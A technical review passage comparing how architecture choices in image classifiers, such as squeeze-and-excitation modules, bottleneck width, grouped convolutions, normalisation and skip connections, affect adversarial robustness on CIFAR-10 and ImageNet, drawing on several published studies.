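Extra capacity could explain only a small part of this. If each extra parameter helped as much as it does in going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, the modules' 2.17 million extra parameters would add about 0.4 points.

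A later comparison further limits how much of the gain added capacity can explain. When Peng and colleagues added SE to a ResNet-50 with an adjusted shape and stem, the parameter count rose only from 25.9 to 26.2 million, while PGD accuracy increased by 1.53 points and clean accuracy by 2.22. Each PGD score is an average over three training runs, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that plain SE can improve robustness, at least under Fast-AT.

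Both ImageNet papers give the reduction ratio as 4, but the parameter count indicates that this is relative to the whole block's input, not the module's own input. A hidden layer a quarter as wide as the module's input would add only 0.63 million parameters to ResNet-50. The reported increase of 2.17 million matches a hidden layer a quarter as wide as the block's input. In twelve of the sixteen blocks, the block's input has four times as many channels as the 3×3 convolution, so the hidden layer is as wide as the module's input and the reduction ratio, as usually defined, is 1.

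The activation inside the module may also matter. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues replaced the hidden layer's ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. This raised PGD accuracy from 32.64% to 33.63% without adding parameters. GELU, another smooth function, gave 33.55%. However, switching from ReLU to SiLU in the module lowered accuracy in a network that already used SiLU in the rest of the block. Each score comes from one training run, so it is unclear whether SiLU or GELU is better.

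### Does the reduction ratio explain the conflict?

Peng and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 experiments had tested plain SE only at $r = 16$, and proposed that this ratio was too large. To test this, they trained WRN-22-10, a wide residual network with 27 million parameters, with six reduction ratios. The table shows their results under standard adversarial training. The hidden widths are the network's channel counts (160, 320 and 640) divided by $r$.

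| Reduction ratio | Hidden width in stages 1, 2 and 3 | Clean | AutoAttack | Change | PGD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | None | 83.82% | 48.38% | | 52.64% | |
| 2 | 80, 160, 320 | 86.95% | 49.14% | +0.76 | 53.48% | +0.84 |
| 4 | 40, 80, 160 | 86.75% | 49.13% | +0.75 | 53.52% | +0.88 |
| 8 | 20, 40, 80 | 86.48% | 49.11% | +0.73 | 53.39% | +0.75 |
| 16 | 10, 20, 40 | 84.97% | 48.89% | +0.51 | 53.04% | +0.40 |
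| 32 | 5, 10, 20 | 83.61% | 48.20% | −0.18 | 52.24% | −0.40 |
| 64 | 2 or 3, 5, 10 | 82.90% | 47.44% | −0.94 | 51.43% | −1.21 |

AutoAttack accuracy falls with each increase in the ratio $r$, by 1.70 points in total, although the first three scores are practically equal. The difference in parameter count is unlikely to be the cause, since SE adds only about 1.6 million parameters even at $r = 2$. WRN-28-10 has 10 million more parameters than WRN-22-10, but its AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.07 points higher under the same training recipe.

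The sign of each change is less certain than the trend. With 10,000 test images and one training run per network, a difference has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points if the networks disagree on 10% of the images. All six changes are measured against the same baseline run. If that run scored half a point too low by chance, the benefit at $r = 16$ would disappear.

Taken at face value, though, SE still helped at $r = 16$, the ratio at which Huang and colleagues saw a loss, so the ratio alone can't explain why the two results have opposite signs. Their residual version also beat the baseline at $r = 64$, by 0.28 points under PGD and 0.98 under CW.

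The hidden layers in the larger network were also not too narrow in absolute terms. The parameter counts imply that its blocks output 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 channels in the three stages, so the hidden layers at $r = 16$ had 64, 128 and 256 values. They were wider than those in WRN-22-10 at $r = 4$, where SE raised accuracy.

At any reduction ratio, an SE module can learn the same constant gate for every image, and the next layer's weights can cancel that constant. A network with SE can therefore reproduce one without it. If adding SE makes the network worse, the cause must be how the network trains or generalises, not the limited capacity of a narrow hidden layer.

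### Other differences between the experiments

The placement of the SE module explains little of the drop in accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues also put SE after the 3×3 convolution, the position used on ImageNet, and accuracy under PGD still fell by 0.39 points. The parameter count for that version implies a hidden layer a quarter as wide as the module's input, so its reduction ratio was effectively 4.

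The training loss is a more likely explanation, since the CIFAR-10 experiment in which accuracy fell used TRADES, while the sweep used standard adversarial training. The Ra version of WRN-22-10, which combines plain SE with changes to depth, width, stem and activation, provides some indirect evidence. It gained 2.92 points of AutoAttack accuracy under standard adversarial training but only 0.65 under TRADES. SE may have contributed to that gap, but so could any of the other changes. Training four networks, WRN-22-10 with and without plain SE under each loss, would settle the question.

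The larger network also had bottleneck blocks and about ten times as many parameters as the wide residual network used in the sweep. Wide residual networks are normally built from basic blocks. Bottleneck blocks alone can't explain the problem, because ResNet-50 also has them and improved on ImageNet.

Chance may account for part of the conflict under attack. At $r = 16$, PGD accuracy changed by −0.62 and +0.40 points, and this gap of 1.02 points is only about twice its likely standard deviation. The 2.06-point gap in clean accuracy, which fell by 0.91 points in the larger network and rose by 1.15 in WRN-22-10, is better evidence of a real disagreement.

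On CIFAR-10, SE mostly improved accuracy on clean images. At $r = 2$, clean accuracy rose by 3.13 points and PGD accuracy by 0.84, so the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 62.8% to 61.5%. On ImageNet, that share rose from 54.6% to 56.4%. SE seems to have made WRN-22-10 a better classifier without making it harder to attack, whereas ResNet-50 improved in both respects.

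*EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a toolkit for training robust vision models, reports that adding SE to ResNet-50 lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.34 points, with a similar drop for ResNet-101. This contradicts the idea that plain SE reliably helps ResNet-50.

The difference between PGD and AutoAttack is unlikely to explain it, because the two tests gave similar changes throughout the CIFAR-10 sweep. The training recipe might explain it, since Peng and colleagues measured SE's separate effect on ImageNet only with Fast-AT, and their standard-training results cover networks with several changes at once. Hidden-layer width could also matter, because their modules were much wider than the stated ratio suggests.

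SE modules are also common in networks that do fairly well after adversarial training. *EasyRobust* reports better results for EfficientNets, which contain them. In the Fast-AT comparison by Peng and colleagues, EfficientNet-B0 reached 26.90% PGD accuracy with 5 million parameters. MobileNetV2, which has 4 million parameters and no SE modules, reached 21.89%. The two networks also differ in activation and some kernel sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the five-point gap is due to SE.

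### RegNetX and RegNetY

The RegNet family allows a closer comparison. RegNetX networks use bottleneck-style blocks without SE, and RegNetY networks add SE. The number in each name gives the approximate compute, so an 8GF network needs about 8 billion multiply-adds per image. Peng and colleagues trained two RegNetX/RegNetY pairs with Fast-AT on ImageNet. Arrows in the table run from RegNetX to RegNetY.

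| Size | Parameters | Clean | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2GF | 15M → 19M | 57.26 → 59.15% | 45.74 → 47.09% | 33.85 → 34.82% | 15.37 → 15.51% |
| 8GF | 40M → 39M | 60.26 → 63.61% | 48.98 → 52.26% | 36.89 → 40.15% | 17.22 → 19.21% |

At 8GF, the network with SE scored higher than the one without it by 3.26 points at 4/255, 1.99 points at 8/255, and 3.35 points on clean images, with slightly fewer parameters and similar compute. These gaps are too large to be noise between single runs, and they are in the same direction as the ResNet-50 results.

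RegNetX and RegNetY differ in more than SE, because their shapes were chosen separately. In the commonly used versions, RegNetX-8GF has 23 blocks and RegNetY-8GF has 17 wider ones, and the two divide their convolutions into groups of different sizes. Greater depth usually helped in the ResNet comparisons, so RegNetY's lead probably didn't come from having fewer blocks, but the effect of group size is harder to judge.

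The smaller pair gives weaker support. RegNetY-3.2GF led by 0.97 points at 4/255 and 0.14 at 8/255, but it has about 4 million more parameters, which alone would add about 0.7 points by the estimate used for ResNet-50. The large gap at 8GF may therefore overstate the effect of SE alone, and the 1.53-point gain in the repeated ResNet-50 comparison is a safer estimate for Fast-AT on ImageNet.

### CBAM, ECA and non-local blocks

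SE is the only attention module that Huang's and Peng's teams varied in their component experiments. Three other well-known modules change the disputed parts of SE.

Efficient channel attention (ECA) keeps SE's channel averages and sigmoid but has no hidden layer, so there is no reduction ratio to choose. It computes each gate from the averages of a few neighbouring channels with a small one-dimensional convolution, which needs only a handful of weights. If plain SE lowers robustness because its hidden layer is too narrow, ECA should avoid the problem, but it should have the same problem if the cause is that gates can suppress a channel almost completely.

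The convolutional block attention module (CBAM) computes its channel gates from the average and maximum of each channel. It then adds a second set of gates, one for each spatial position. Both sets multiply the features by values between 0 and 1, so the argument for an extra skip connection applies to each.

For each position, a non-local block computes a weighted sum of the features at all positions, with larger weights for more similar features, and adds the result to the original features. This addition is the kind of skip connection that distinguishes residual SE from plain SE. The nearest evidence in the component studies comes from vision transformers, which use a similar operation throughout. But Singh's team compared small transformers with isotropic ConvNeXts, a change that replaces every convolutional block, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of adding a few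 non-local blocks to a ResNet.

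## The layout of the residual block

The order and width of the layers inside a residual block affect robustness even when the number of parameters stays the same. Huang and colleagues changed the block of their largest CIFAR-10 network step by step and raised its PGD accuracy from 56.78% to 60.48%. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues gained one or two points by changing the widths and grouping of the convolutions, but lost up to eight by removing activations.

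### Block types and activation order

The table lists the layers of each block in order. BN stands for batch normalisation, and "add" marks where the skip connection rejoins the block.

| Block | Post-activation | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3×3, BN, ReLU, 3×3, BN, add, ReLU | BN, ReLU, 3×3, BN, ReLU, 3×3, add |
| Bottleneck | 1×1 (narrows), BN, ReLU, 3×3, BN, ReLU, 1×1 (widens), BN, add, ReLU | BN, ReLU, 1×1 (narrows), BN, ReLU, 3×3, BN, ReLU, 1×1 (widens), add |
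| Inverted bottleneck | As the bottleneck, but the first 1×1 widens and the last one narrows | As the bottleneck, with the same reversal |

In the post-activation order, the last ReLU comes after the addition, so it also changes the values that arrive through the skip connection. In the pre-activation order, those values pass to the next block unchanged.

Huang and colleagues compared all six versions at four network sizes, with 4 to 11 blocks per stage. Pre-activation made the basic block substantially more robust. It had little effect on the other two blocks, helping the bottleneck slightly in large networks and the inverted bottleneck slightly in small ones.

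When every network used pre-activation, the basic block was the most robust at small sizes and the bottleneck was the most robust at large sizes. The inverted bottleneck did not beat the other two at any size, and the team dropped it.

Standard wide residual networks already use pre-activation, the better order. In the final comparisons by Huang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 has the same CIFAR-10 scores as the pre-activation basic network in their block study. ResNet-50 uses post-activation, but it has bottleneck blocks, for which the order mattered little on CIFAR-10.

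### Grouped and hierarchical convolutions

An ordinary convolution connects every input channel to every output channel. A grouped convolution divides the channels into $g$ groups and processes each group separately, which reduces the number of weights to

$$\frac{k^2 C_{in} C_{out}}{g}.$$

Huang and colleagues call this an aggregated convolution. A depthwise convolution is the extreme case, with one channel per group.

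A hierarchical convolution also splits the channels, but links the parts in a chain. For parts $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and 3×3 convolutions $K_2, \dots, K_s$, the usual design computes

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = K_2(x_2), \qquad y_i = K_i(x_i + y_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i > 2,$$

and joins the results. With eight parts, the last one depends on up to seven convolutions in a row and on a window of 15×15 grid positions, while the first passes through unchanged. A single block thus combines features at several scales.

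Huang and colleagues chose four groups and eight parts after trying several values in a small network. They report that both designs helped the bottleneck block across a wide range of sizes. Grouping made the basic block less robust.

### From the basic block to RobustResBlock

The next table shows what each change added in the largest network. All five versions use pre-activation and TRADES training, and the attacks are the same as in the squeeze-and-excitation tests. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

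| Block | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 CW | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78 ± 0.13% | 54.52% | 56.93% | 29.76 ± 0.14% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 57.49 ± 0.21% | 55.07% | 59.24% | 32.08 ± 0.26% | 28.61% |
| + grouped | 85.47% | 57.50 ± 0.28% | 55.53% | 59.27% | 31.63 ± 0.36% | 28.80% |
| + hierarchical | 86.29% | 59.48 ± 0.12% | 56.94% | 59.32% | 33.46 ± 0.22% | 29.65% |
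| + residual SE | 86.55% | 60.48 ± 0.00% | 57.78% | 60.22% | 33.88 ± 0.03% | 29.91% |

The bottleneck raised PGD accuracy by 0.71 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.32 on CIFAR-100. Assuming three runs per score and 10% disagreement between networks, as before, these differences have a standard error of about 0.35 points. The CIFAR-10 gain is about twice that, and the CIFAR-100 gain is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

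Grouping had no clear effect. PGD accuracy rose by 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.45 on CIFAR-100, and both changes are within the noise. CW accuracy rose slightly on both datasets. These results give little support to the claim that grouping consistently helps, at least at this size.

The hierarchical convolution produced the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 1.98 points, and a similar gain of 1.83 points on CIFAR-100. Both gains are far larger than the reported deviations. Accuracy under the CW attack also rose.

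Residual SE added 1.00 point on CIFAR-10 but only 0.42 on CIFAR-100, a gain too small to distinguish from test-set noise. The deviation of 0.00 reported for the final CIFAR-10 score may be a misprint or come from a single run, since it would otherwise require every run to classify almost exactly the same number of test images correctly.

The whole sequence raised PGD accuracy by 3.70 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.12 on CIFAR-100. The five networks are closely matched in parameters and compute, so total size cannot explain these gains.

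However, keeping the total number of parameters constant changed how each network distributes its weights. Grouping removes three quarters of the weights in a 3×3 convolution, so the grouped network must be wider somewhere to reach 265 million parameters. The reported totals are consistent with a middle layer 1.5 times as wide as in the plain bottleneck, and twice as wide when the convolution is also hierarchical. This matches the published specifications of the finished networks, where the middle layer in most stages has half as many channels as the block's output, compared with a quarter in an ordinary bottleneck.

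At these widths, the 3×3 convolutions hold about 53% of a block's weights in the plain bottleneck, 30% in the grouped version and 6% in the hierarchical one. The longest path through the block also grows from three convolutions to nine. The 1.98-point gain could therefore come from the mixture of scales, the wider middle layer or the extra depth. Testing a hierarchical block with the original middle width would help separate these causes.

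Huang and colleagues' final design, RobustResBlock, is a pre-activation bottleneck with a grouped, hierarchical 3×3 convolution and residual SE at a reduction ratio of 64. It keeps ReLU and batch normalisation.

### Bottleneck width on ImageNet

In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues varied the width of the middle layer directly. They adjusted the block outputs to keep the network's size nearly constant, and again used Fast-AT and ten-step PGD at 4/255. The bottleneck multiplier is the width of the middle layer divided by the width of the block's output. Early stages are stages 1 and 2, and late stages are 3 and 4.

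| Bottleneck multiplier | Output channels in stages 1 to 4 | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 320, 672, 1,456, 3,136 | 53.47% | 30.11% |
| 0.25 (ResNet-50) | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 0.5 | 128, 256, 568, 1,304 | 55.31% | 30.52% |
| 1 | 64, 144, 320, 720 | 53.07% | 29.54% |
| 2 | 32, 72, 168, 384 | 51.17% | 27.32% |
| 4 | 16, 32, 88, 200 | 47.67% | 25.30% |
| 0.5 early, 0.25 late | 128, 256, 1,024, 2,048 | 56.11% | 31.26% |
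| 4 early, 0.25 late | 24, 48, 1,024, 2,048 | 55.78% | 30.79% |
| 0.25 early, 2 late | 256, 512, 168, 384 | 52.33% | 28.52% |

Multipliers from 0.125 to 0.5 gave nearly the same PGD accuracy. Above 0.5, accuracy fell steadily, by 5.13 points at a multiplier of 4. Peng and colleagues concluded that inverted bottlenecks reduce robustness, especially in the later stages. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result, although Huang and colleagues found only that the inverted design had no advantage.

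The versions with different early and late stages suggest that the losses may come from narrow outputs in the last stage rather than from the inverted shape itself. Inverted blocks in the first two stages did no harm, even though their skip connections carried only 24 and 48 channels. All the networks with clear losses had narrow outputs in the last stage. At a multiplier of 4, the final layer has only 200 features for distinguishing 1,000 classes, compared with 2,048 in ResNet-50. Having so few features could lower both clean and robust accuracy.

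The convolution type also matters. Inverted bottlenecks usually use a depthwise convolution, so a wide middle layer needs little computation. Peng and colleagues kept the ordinary 3×3 convolution, which is why they had to shrink the outputs so much. ConvNeXt, which uses inverted bottlenecks with depthwise convolutions, does well under stronger training recipes.

### Groups on ImageNet

Splitting the 3×3 convolution into two groups raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy from 30.43% to 32.09% and its clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.31%. The saved parameters were used to widen the last two stages, so some of the 1.66-point gain in PGD accuracy may come from width.

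Using more than two groups brought smaller gains or none. PGD accuracy was 31.52% with four groups, 30.07% with eight, 31.03% with sixteen and 30.45% with a depthwise convolution. Peng and colleagues describe this as a gradual decline, but accuracy was higher with sixteen groups than with eight, and each result comes from one run. Varying the number of groups between stages did not beat using two throughout.

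The depthwise network has very few weights in its 3×3 convolutions, yet it matched ResNet-50 in PGD accuracy and scored only 0.92 points lower on clean images. Evidently, the 1×1 convolutions can do nearly all the mixing between channels without a loss of robustness. RobustResBlock, which has about 6% of its weights in the 3×3 convolutions, supports the same conclusion.

A large number of groups need not be a disadvantage. ResNeXt-50, an established variant of ResNet-50 with 32 groups and 25 million parameters, reached 33.08% PGD accuracy in the same study, 2.65 points above ResNet-50 and 0.99 above the two-group version. ResNeXt-50 keeps ResNet-50's output widths and uses the parameters saved by grouping to double the width of the middle layer, whereas Peng and colleagues kept the multiplier at 0.25 in their group experiments. How a network uses the saved parameters may matter more than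 the number of groups.

The two teams' results on grouped convolutions are hard to compare because the teams widened their networks in different places and the networks differ tenfold in size. With four groups, PGD accuracy rose by 1.09 points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gain was also smaller with a better baseline. Two groups added only 0.61 points to a ResNet-50 whose blocks Peng and colleagues had already redistributed across the stages.

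Neither ImageNet study tests hierarchical convolutions or compares the basic block with the bottleneck at equal size. ResNet-18 uses basic blocks and ResNet-50 uses bottlenecks, but comparing them doesn't isolate the block type because ResNet-50 has more than twice as many parameters. Hierarchical convolutions and the switch to bottlenecks are the two largest steps toward RobustResBlock that don't involve SE, and neither has a controlled test on full-size photographs.

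### Dense connections

A residual block receives the output of the block before it. In a densely connected network, it also receives the outputs of earlier blocks in the same stage. Peng and colleagues added such connections to ResNet-50. They defined the "dense ratio" as the number of preceding outputs that form each block's input.

ResNet-50 had a PGD accuracy of 30.43%. The networks with ratios of 2, 3, 4 and 5 scored 30.73%, 29.39%, 30.52% and 30.07%, respectively. The 0.30-point gain at a ratio of 2 is within the noise between single runs, and the higher ratios show no consistent trend. Clean accuracy fell in all four networks, by 0.16 to 2.64 points.

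Dense connections did not help in this modification of ResNet-50, but they may help in networks designed around them. DenseNet-161, with 29 million parameters, reached 35.35% PGD accuracy under the same training recipe, 1.45 points more than the larger ResNet-101. DenseNets concatenate earlier feature maps, which enlarges the input of each layer. The modified ResNet-50 had 25.56 million parameters at every dense ratio, so its extra connections did not enlarge any layer's input. DenseNet-161 is also much deeper than ResNet-50 and uses pre-activation, so its score cannot be attributed to the connections alone.

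### Removing activations and normalisation

Some newer networks have only one activation per block. To test whether ResNet-50 would benefit from fewer, Peng and colleagues removed one or two of the three ReLUs in each block, in every combination, and did the same with the three batch normalisation (BN) layers. The first BN and first ReLU follow the first 1×1 convolution. The third BN comes just before the addition, and the third ReLU just after it.

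| Layers kept | ReLU: clean | ReLU: PGD | BN: clean | BN: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 30.43% | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| Second and third | 54.81% | 30.34% | 56.18% | 31.61% |
| First and third | 53.91% | 29.62% | 56.04% | 31.34% |
| First and second | 51.54% | 27.05% | 54.15% | 29.59% |
| Third only | 51.03% | 28.15% | 54.47% | 30.13% |
| Second only | 47.18% | 24.12% | 54.55% | 30.06% |
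| First only | 44.21% | 22.24% | 54.44% | 29.72% |

Removing activations never helped. *Robust Principles* reports an average PGD accuracy of 29.00% with two activations per block and 24.84% with one. These are averages of the rows above, not results from a second experiment.

The averages also don't show how much a ReLU's position matters. Removing the first ReLU lowered PGD accuracy by 0.09 points, which is no measurable loss, while removing the third lowered it by 3.38 points. Among the networks with one ReLU per block, accuracy ranged from 22.24% with the first to 28.15% with the third.

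The good result for the third ReLU is surprising, because a block with only that ReLU has no activation between its three convolutions. Once training has fixed the normalisation constants, the three convolutions amount to a single linear operation. The third ReLU, which follows the addition, contributes more to this network than either of the others.

This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results for pre-activation. A pre-activation block also has no ReLU after the addition, but the next block starts with one, so an activation still separates the last convolution of one block from the first convolution of the next. Removing ResNet-50's third ReLU leaves only normalisation and the addition between those two convolutions. Peng and colleagues tested only deleting the activation, not moving it. They suggested that the loss of the last ReLU explains a failed attempt to imitate DenseNet's pre-activation.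 A network with a dense ratio of 5 and no third ReLU scored 26.15%, close to the 27.05% for removing that ReLU alone.

Removing the first batch normalisation (BN) layer raised PGD accuracy by 1.18 points and removing the second raised it by 0.91, but removing the third lowered it by 0.84. Every network without the third BN scored below ResNet-50. This may be because the third BN controls the size of the block's correction before the addition, though Peng and colleagues did not test this.

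The gain from removing the first BN is probably smaller than 1.18 points. That figure comes from the best of six variants, each run once, and the same change added only 0.40 points when the team applied it as the last step toward RobArch-S. The 0.40-point gain is below the half-point threshold for a difference between single runs.

Replacing batch normalisation lowered accuracy much more. Instance normalisation rescales each channel separately for each image, which discards information about how strongly the channel responded to that image overall. ResNet-50 with instance normalisation reached only 8.54% PGD accuracy and 17.15% clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training that barely converged.

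Huang and colleagues also found instance normalisation worse than batch normalisation, by a margin that varied greatly between datasets. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.43% to 49.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.35% to 22.68% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet it roughly halved, from 16.25% to 8.18%, and clean accuracy dropped from 42.09% to 17.25%. The ImageNet collapse fits this pattern of greater harm on harder datasets. Group normalisation, which rescales small sets of channels together, had slightly higher PGD accuracy than batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 (55.82% against 55.36%), but batch normalisation ranked first overall across the datasets and attacks.

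### Do skip connections help the defender or the attacker?

Researchers disagree about whether skip connections improve robustness. Huang and colleagues considered it well established that skip connections help, and chose residual networks partly for that reason. They cite *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey, 2020), which studies networks that compute their features by solving an optimisation problem iteratively. The method, called deep pursuit, revises the features of all layers together.

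Without skip connections, information needed many iterations to travel through the layers, and robustness improved slowly. With them, deep pursuit outperformed a layer-by-layer alternative almost immediately. This explanation applies only to iterative networks, because an ordinary ResNet makes a single pass through its layers. Huang and colleagues included a basic block without its skip connection as a control in their comparison, but they report no finding about it.

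The opposite argument is that a skip connection gives a perturbation an open path through the network. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, developed it with stability theory from control engineering. Let $\Delta u$ be a change in a block's input and $\Delta y$ the resulting change in its output. Their condition for a robust block is

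$$\Delta u^\top \Delta y - \delta\,\|\Delta y\|^2 - \nu\,\|\Delta u\|^2 \geq 0 .$$

The constants $\delta$ and $\nu$ describe how tightly the output follows the input. When both are positive, the output can change by at most $1/\delta$ times as much as the input, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. For a residual block, $\Delta y = \Delta u + \Delta F$. Substituting this shows that the correction $F$ must satisfy the same kind of condition with a larger constant,

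$$\delta' = \frac{\delta}{1 - 2\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For example, suppose the whole block may amplify a change by at most a factor of 5, so $\delta = 0.2$. Then $\delta' = 1/3$, and $F$ alone may amplify a change by at most a factor of 3. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that residual blocks are less robust than plain layers unless training restricts their weights more strictly.

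The derivation compares a block with and without a skip connection while holding the limit on amplification fixed. Trained blocks would differ in other ways too, because a plain block has to carry all the useful information through its convolutions, while a residual block can learn a small correction, or one that partly cancels the perturbation. The bound also concerns the worst case under $\ell_2$ perturbations, whereas the component studies use $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

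Experiments in the same work test a method of restricting the weights. On ImageNet, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a single-step $\ell_2$ attack from 57% to 61% at the smallest budget. This result supports the restriction, but the experiments don't test the effect of the skip connections.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) provides experimental evidence that attackers can exploit these connections. The gradient of a residual block is the sum of a direct term from the skip connection and a term from the convolutions. The researchers built attacks on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 using one term or the other at each of its last three blocks. Attacks that followed the skip connections succeeded more often, both on the network itself and on other networks. Their Skip Gradient Method therefore gives more weight to the direct term:

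$$I + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection. Attacks built this way transferred better to other networks, and more skip connections in the source network improved transfer further.

A network can be a good source of transferable attacks without being easier to defend. The direct gradients through skip connections also reach the early layers during adversarial training and may help the network learn. To settle whether skip connections affect robustness, researchers would need to train matched networks with and without them and report AutoAttack accuracy at several depths.

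The usual case for pre-activation also rests on these direct paths. With no ReLU after the addition, the output of block $L$ within a stage is the input of an earlier block $l$ plus all the corrections in between:

$$x_{L+1} = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L} F_i(x_i).$$

With pre-activation, gradients can flow back through the sum without passing through an activation at every block, which makes deep networks easier to train. This could explain why the basic block did better with pre-activation on CIFAR-10. But the large basic and bottleneck networks both have 33 blocks and the same number of additions, so if the unobstructed path were the only cause, both should gain by similar amounts. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the basic block depends so much more on the order.

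## Combining the components: the robust architecture families

Combining components improves robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues combined four kinds of change in one ResNet-50 and raised its PGD accuracy on ImageNet from 30.59% to 39.65%, a gain of 9.06 points. The separate gains from the same changes total 12.77 points. The combined network, Ra ResNet-50, is still more robust than ResNet-101, which has about 19 million more parameters and scored 33.90% under the same Fast-AT recipe. The three network families built this way are RobArch, RobustResNet and the Ra networks.

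### From ResNet-50 to Ra ResNet-50

Each row of the table adds one change to the network in the row above. The parameter count stays between 25.7 and 26.2 million. Gains are in percentage points, and the last column gives the gain from making the change in an otherwise unmodified ResNet-50.

| Change | PGD 4/255 afterwards | Gain, clean | Gain, 2/255 | Gain, 4/255 | Gain, 8/255 | Gain alone, 4/255 |
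|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and width | 33.87% | 1.80 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| Stem: postponed downsampling, 96 channels | 34.90% | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 2.49 and 1.47 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) | 36.43% | 2.22 | 2.36 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 2.05 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.65% | 1.80 | 2.52 | 3.22 | 2.54 | 3.48 |
| Total | | 5.97 | 8.66 | 9.06 | 6.35 | 12.77 |

The new depths and widths, together with the SiLU activation, account for 6.50 of the 9.06 points gained at 4/255. The stem and SE account for the other 2.56, or 28%. SE helps clean accuracy most, contributing 37% of the total gain there but only 9% at 8/255.

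Ra ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and also harder to attack. Of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, ResNet-50 still classifies 54.6% correctly under PGD at 4/255, compared with 63.9% for Ra ResNet-50. The higher clean accuracy alone would have raised accuracy under attack by only about 3.3 points. The other 5.8 points come from the attack succeeding less often.

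### How the order changes each component's share

Let $a(S)$ be the accuracy of ResNet-50 with a set of changes $S$. The gain from adding a further change $c$ is

$$g(c \mid S) = a(S \cup \{c\}) - a(S).$$

Gains add up only if $g$ is the same for every $S$. This is clearly not true of the stem, whose two changes gained 2.49 and 1.47 points separately but only 1.03 together once the network had its new depths and widths. It is nearly true of SiLU, which gained 3.48 points alone and 3.22 as the last step. SE is in between, with a shortfall of 0.52 points. That could be noise, or it could be because the network was narrowed to make room for the SE modules, which was not done when SE was tested alone.

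The stem's small share therefore depends partly on its place in the sequence. With the new depths, widths and stem, the network reaches 34.90% in whatever order they are added. Postponed downsampling, one of the stem's two changes, reached 33.08% alone. If the stem came first and its two changes together did at least as well, the depth and width step would add at most 1.82 points instead of 3.28, and the stem would have the larger share. Researchers could remove the effect of order by averaging each component's gain over all 24 possible orders, which requires training 16 combinations. The two ImageNet papers report seven of the 16.

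The overlap may occur because the new depths put more blocks in the early stages, where the grid is finer. Those blocks may already provide some of what the gentler stem provides, though Peng and colleagues did not test this.

*RobArch* splits the same path into smaller steps, with one training run for each. Peng and colleagues gained 2.90 points from redistributing the blocks, 0.61 from splitting the 3×3 convolutions into two groups, 0.92 from the stem, 1.75 from SE and 2.87 from SiLU. Removing the first batch normalisation layer from each block then added 0.40, for a total of 9.45 points. When the same changes are made separately, their gains add up to 15.87. Some of that difference comes from selection, because several of the separate gains are from the best of many variants and are probably too high.

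### Combinations that lowered robustness

Some combinations work less well than one of their components alone. *RobArch*, by Peng and colleagues, tested three width changes separately and together. The first doubled the bottleneck multiplier in stages 1 and 2 to 0.5, which in the separate test meant halving the output channels of those stages and leaving their middle layers unchanged. The second split the 3×3 convolutions into two groups, and the third made the channels grow more slowly from stage to stage. Each change alone added at least 0.83 points, the gain from the new multiplier, but all three together added only 0.61. The combined network has 1.1 million fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but a difference that small is unlikely to reduce the gain by more than a point.

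The activation inside the SE module is an even clearer example. Switching it from ReLU to SiLU added 0.99 points of PGD accuracy when the rest of the network used ReLU. When the rest of the block used SiLU, the same switch lowered PGD accuracy from 39.48% to 38.24% and clean accuracy by 1.72 points. Both results come from single runs, but the difference between +0.99 and −1.24 points is well beyond the usual noise.

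Peng and colleagues built RobArch-S step by step. This method avoids harmful combinations, but it cannot find changes that help only in pairs, and an early choice affects every later one.

### Rules for depth and width

All three families put less capacity in the last stage than standard networks do. According to Huang and colleagues, a different team, led by Hanxun Huang, showed in 2021 that a smaller last stage makes a wide residual network more robust. That team attributed the gain to a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. But it failed to find a joint rule for depth and width, as combining its best depth and width settings did worse than using the width setting alone.

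For ImageNet, *RobArch* recommends 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in the four stages, instead of ResNet-50's 3, 4, 6 and 3. The three blocks in ResNet-50's last stage hold about 15 million of its 25.6 million parameters. Removing two of them cuts 8.9 million parameters, about as many as the thirteen extra blocks in the earlier stages add.

More generally, the rule is that depth should rise over the first three stages and the third should have more than three times as many blocks as the fourth. Of the 22 four-stage arrangements that Peng and colleagues compared with ResNet-50, four fit this pattern. They scored between 31.91% and 33.33%, and the best of the other 18 scored 32.65%. The number of blocks does not fully explain the advantage, since another 27-block arrangement (2, 12, 12, 1) reached only 31.45%. The exact numbers matter less than the pattern, since the arrangements (2, 7, 13, 1) and (2,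 9, 13, 1) differ by just two blocks and 0.93 points.

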